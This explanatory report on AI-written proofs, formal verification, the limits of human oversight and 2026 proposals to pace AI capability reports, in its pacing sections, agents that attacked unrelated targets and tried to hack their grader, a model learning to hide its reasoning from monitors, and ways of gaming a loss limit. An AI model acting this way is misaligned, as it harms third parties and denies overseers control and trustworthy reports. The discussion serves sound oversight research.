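v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by substituting the numbers, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short computer program that verifies the map. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

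People can verify the map without understanding it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the coefficients.

### What the proof checker Lean guarantees

Most theorems need a long chain of reasoning, which mathematicians can write in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

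Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to check that this is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

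Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. If a slip limited the theorem to exponents both above 3 and below 3, no exponent would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A Lean file may also prove something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

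Reading a theorem's statement can itself be a big job. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

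### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was an easier case for checkers because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof written with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The code has about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it.

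The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, so volunteers also ran checkers written by other people. One of these checked the whole exported proof in 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

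The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein (2026) worked with three AI systems to write a 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. As of 22 November, the guide still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them, although the Lean code proves everything the theorem needs.

The next result, VP ≠ VNP, came three days after Alpöge's. It concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent, you choose one number from each row, never using a column twice, and multiply them. You do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5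 6 and 7 8 9, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

The change of signs greatly affects how many operations are needed. A computer can find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in under a million operations, but the best known method for the permanent needs more than 10³⁰. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using only additions and multiplications can avoid this kind of growth. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle the P versus NP problem, since ordinary computers can also manipulate individual bits.

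Anthropic published a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, both written by Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. OpenAI released an independent proof the same day. People checking a result like this need to read the definitions and the statement, which are far shorter than the proof.

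Outsiders also need to be able to run the check. Anthropic sent Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the Xena post's author, but his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

### The objection from Fields medalists

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

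The medalists say the proxy used to work because a person's solution to a famous problem nearly always contained new ideas. Other mathematicians then simplified those ideas over years of talks and discussions until students could learn them. AI systems can supply the answer without that process. The medalists fear that a large number of true-or-false verdicts could harm mathematics, because nobody would develop the ideas behind them.

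Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. For instance, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

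Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can accept proofs that nobody grasps as a whole. It is weaker evidence that they will keep up with AI-written proofs, because people wrote the classification over decades, while Claude wrote its Fermat proof in 11 days. The medalists' strongest point about oversight is that whoever reads the next statement must know the subject well enough to see that a definition is wrong, and mathematicians have traditionally gained that knowledge by working through proofs.

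### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software developers can use the same kind of checker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs are about particular programs, so the theorems of Turing and Rice do not rule them out.

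The project started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since even a 100-byte file has about 10²⁴⁰ possible contents. Claude instead proved that the test program would end normally on every input up to 64 megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs fill about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

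The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that it covers particular entry points in each library and a simplified model of one type of chip and operating system. Most laptops and phones use other chips, so they run different compiled code. A useless program could also pass if it never crashed, such as a document-reading library that always returned a blank page.

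A proof shows that a program has a stated property, but people still have to judge whether it is the right property. This problem is called the specification gap. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that outputs nothing meets this specification. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the numbers the program was given, which is easy to add once somebody notices the omission.

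Many of the rules that real software should follow are unwritten. An online shop should not refund the same order twice, but a program that does so won't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling what the software should do. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the project on the 123 libraries supports their argument. It could proceed at that scale because every library already had fuzz tests that Claude could turn into specifications.

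Sometimes a fuller specification exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the format's published standard. But no standard defines when an AI agent has handled a customer's complaint fairly.

### When the only checker is a person

People have to judge most work themselves, and AI increases how much there is to judge. For example, roughly 400 of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came without Lean code, so people have to read them. According to Xena, three of these have since been retracted because of a sign error. Checking all 400 would take one mathematician about 15 years, at two weeks a paper.

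The same arithmetic applies to code review. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to submit twice as many code changes as before. A developer who used to spend five hours a week on reviews must now spend ten, look at each change for half as long, or let the backlog grow. If a team can review 50 changes a week and receives 60, its backlog reaches 100 after ten weeks, and each new change waits two weeks for review.

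Automatic tests can take over only some of this work. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes these tests. They may reject a working change because it would make the code harder to maintain, which a test of the program's output can't detect.

In experimental science, even if AI gives a laboratory ten times as many hypotheses, testing one may still take a two-year trial, so scientists need good judgement to choose which to test first.

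### Human approval at machine speed

Human approval can lose much of its value when people have little time to investigate. Suppose an AI system at a bank recommends freezing 1,000 accounts a day for suspected fraud, and a person has to approve each freeze. Even with reviews running around the clock, that is one approval every 86 seconds. If ten teams share the work at all hours, each has about 14 minutes per account.

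More time doesn't always help a reviewer catch a mistake. If a bank's file on a customer is out of date, the reviewer could study it for an hour and still wrongly approve freezing the customer's account. They would need new information, such as what the customer could tell them by phone. The bank can unfreeze the account later, but some decisions are irreversible, and Wiener warned that understanding those mistakes afterwards is too late.

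### Where checking is enough

Checking a result can replace understanding it when people can state exactly what counts as correct, read that statement themselves, and run a checker that the AI system can't influence. Theorems about well-established concepts meet all three conditions. Software meets them for one property at a time. It comes closest to meeting them in full when a published standard, such as a file format specification, already defines what the program should do.

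Tests and other partial checks are still useful elsewhere because they remove errors before a person has to look. The remaining decisions depend on people who know the subject and have time to examine each case. AI research needs both kinds of oversight. A proof could show that a program calculates a model's score by the right formula, but researchers would still have to decide whether the score measures anything they care about.

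## Proposals to hold capability to the pace of oversight, 2026

Developers can hold their models back when the models improve faster than anyone can check them. Wiener argued in 1960 that human understanding has to develop in step with a machine's performance, and pacing tries to achieve this by slowing the machine. Companies agree on a limit to capability, pass it only when their oversight has reached a stated standard, and then agree on the next limit.

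Pacing makes oversight less dependent on forecasts. If models will need a monitoring method in one year but it takes three to develop, capability stays at the limit for two years. If the method takes four years, capability stays there for three. People still need forecasts to estimate how soon models will reach the limit, and therefore how soon they have to agree on a limit.

### A floor under pretraining loss

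On 22 November, in the post that made OpenAI's loss record public, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Since a lower loss means a better model, each limit on loss would be a minimum.

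Pachocki chose loss because he thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from models getting better at predicting text, whether people or AI systems do the research. He does not know which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well in that range. Another advantage of loss is that researchers calculate it from a model's predictions, without placing the model in a scenario it might recognise as a test.

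Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest tracking progress towards these limits by loss, as Pachocki does, but loss can't measure how far a model exceeds people, because language models already predict text better than people do and are still worse at some kinds of work.

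Altman explained his reasons on a podcast released on 6 December. Tom Sanders (2026) quotes him in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* as saying that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control". This claim is weaker than Dyson's and easier to defend, since an operator who can't predict what a model will do may not know when to stop it. Altman wants governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. He doesn't think the limit has to be permanent because, like Kurzweil, he expects people to get smarter.

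### Staying within the limit while gaining capability

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a loss limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises: loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

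OpenAI's models show how much the first drawback matters. Suppose companies had agreed in early 2024 that no model's loss could fall below 0.90. The losses and capability scores here are from oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed by a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

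OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without breaking the agreement. That 22-point gain equals more than three and a half years of progress at the 6 points a year that was normal before reasoning models. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, even though it was less capable than o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from training done after pretraining.

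A limit on loss alone might therefore have done little in those years. It would do more now that loss is falling again.

The third drawback Kaplan names could make oversight worse. During reinforcement learning, GPT-6 Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. If a loss limit led companies to use more reinforcement learning, the resulting models could be harder to monitor than the ones the limit ruled out.

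Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### Cheating on the measure

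A company could also raise its reported loss without making its model much weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

The cheat also works in a milder form. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Each of them has a loss of 100, which adds 0.1 to the average loss. A model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.68 scores about 0.78 and appears to be well within a limit of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice anything this crude, but it may be unclear whether a subtler change, such as a new training objective, counts as cheating.

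Even companies that report honestly can produce loss figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 960. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second falls below a minimum of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

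### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A limit on finished models does not stop researchers from discovering better methods, and Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.70 for a year while researchers find methods that would have lowered it to 0.60. When the limit ends, one large training run could use all of those methods, and its overseers would face a year's progress at once.

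Developers could lower the floor gradually, but a rival that stole the methods would not have to go slowly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman prefers to cap computing power, he writes in a reply to Davidmanheim. A cap that makes companies move chips away from AI research creates an overhang of its own, because they can move the chips back.

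Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained before it, which people could use to improve oversight. They are less confident that the limit would hold back self-improvement. Reinforcement learning may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

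### Amodei's plan and the 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief executive two months before Pachocki's post, gave two reasons for pacing. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

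Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how dangerous ones might behave. He argues that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some bank regulators have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
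2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

His follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

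Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei considers valuable. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

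### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy also contains a threshold based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

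Anthropic has either met these conditions or come close. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic later said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

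METR's estimate of a doubled pace has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR called it only plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The wording favours Cotra's reading, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling for which AI is a plausible cause. A threshold based on pace has an advantage over a loss limit, since it counts gains from reinforcement learning. But a change of pace becomes clear only after several models, and by then the company has been using them for months.

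### What governments require and propose

In the United States the main commitments are voluntary. Leaders of large technology companies backed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It includes internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was considering whether to make the accord binding.

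Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Overseers are also expected to remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. When police identify someone by remote face recognition, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

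The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the safety components of regulated products. Article 14 sets no minimum share of a system's errors that an overseer must catch. A bank could train its staff and give them an override button, yet leave them too little time to investigate each case. AI research is not one of the listed uses, so the article doesn't cover the agents that help a company build its next model.

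Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would cover more countries than a British law, but so far it sets no level of capability at which anyone would have to stop.

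Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This is close to the relinquishment that Bill Joy called for in 2000. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority.

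### Objections to pacing

Nobody can yet say what standard of oversight would be enough. Stein-Perlman argues that there is no known way to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon. Without a reachable standard, a limit on capability could last indefinitely, or companies under commercial pressure could settle for a weak standard.

Partial standards are possible, however. An agreement could require a monitor to catch all 300 sabotage attempts by a model that evaluators had told to evade it. If the attempts were independent and typical, catching them all would make a miss rate above 1% unlikely. Passing would not prove the monitor adequate, because the model might not have tried its hardest, but a monitor that failed would clearly not be ready. Larsen and colleagues see no reason to wait for a standard, because they consider today's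 oversight and security plainly inadequate.

Rivals may also refuse to take part. The Star reported in October that President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers this concern by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A company six months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead, but it could not wait two years. A short pause therefore needs no agreement with China, but the year or two that Amodei hopes for might.

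For American companies, the obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and that a slowdown can protect the leader. Embedded evaluators would help outsiders check whether companies comply, but a company that can redact their findings still controls much of what the public learns.

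Limits would also have drawbacks if progress were about to slow by itself. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, acknowledges the harm that delay can do. The drawbacks depend on the type of limit. If loss went back to falling as slowly as it did before 2026, it might be years before a limit of 0.70 held anyone back, but a fixed waiting period would delay the use of every new model, however slowly models improved. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations change more slowly than AI does, holding back capability would also do less to protect society at large.

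A ban may also cover ordinary systems. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar's narrower ban needs a careful definition too, because a rule against AI that helps improve AI could cover both a student's coding assistant and a company's research agents. Lawmakers could exempt models trained with little computing power, but the cut-off of 10²⁶ operations in California's frontier AI law would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would cover Anthropic but not the student.
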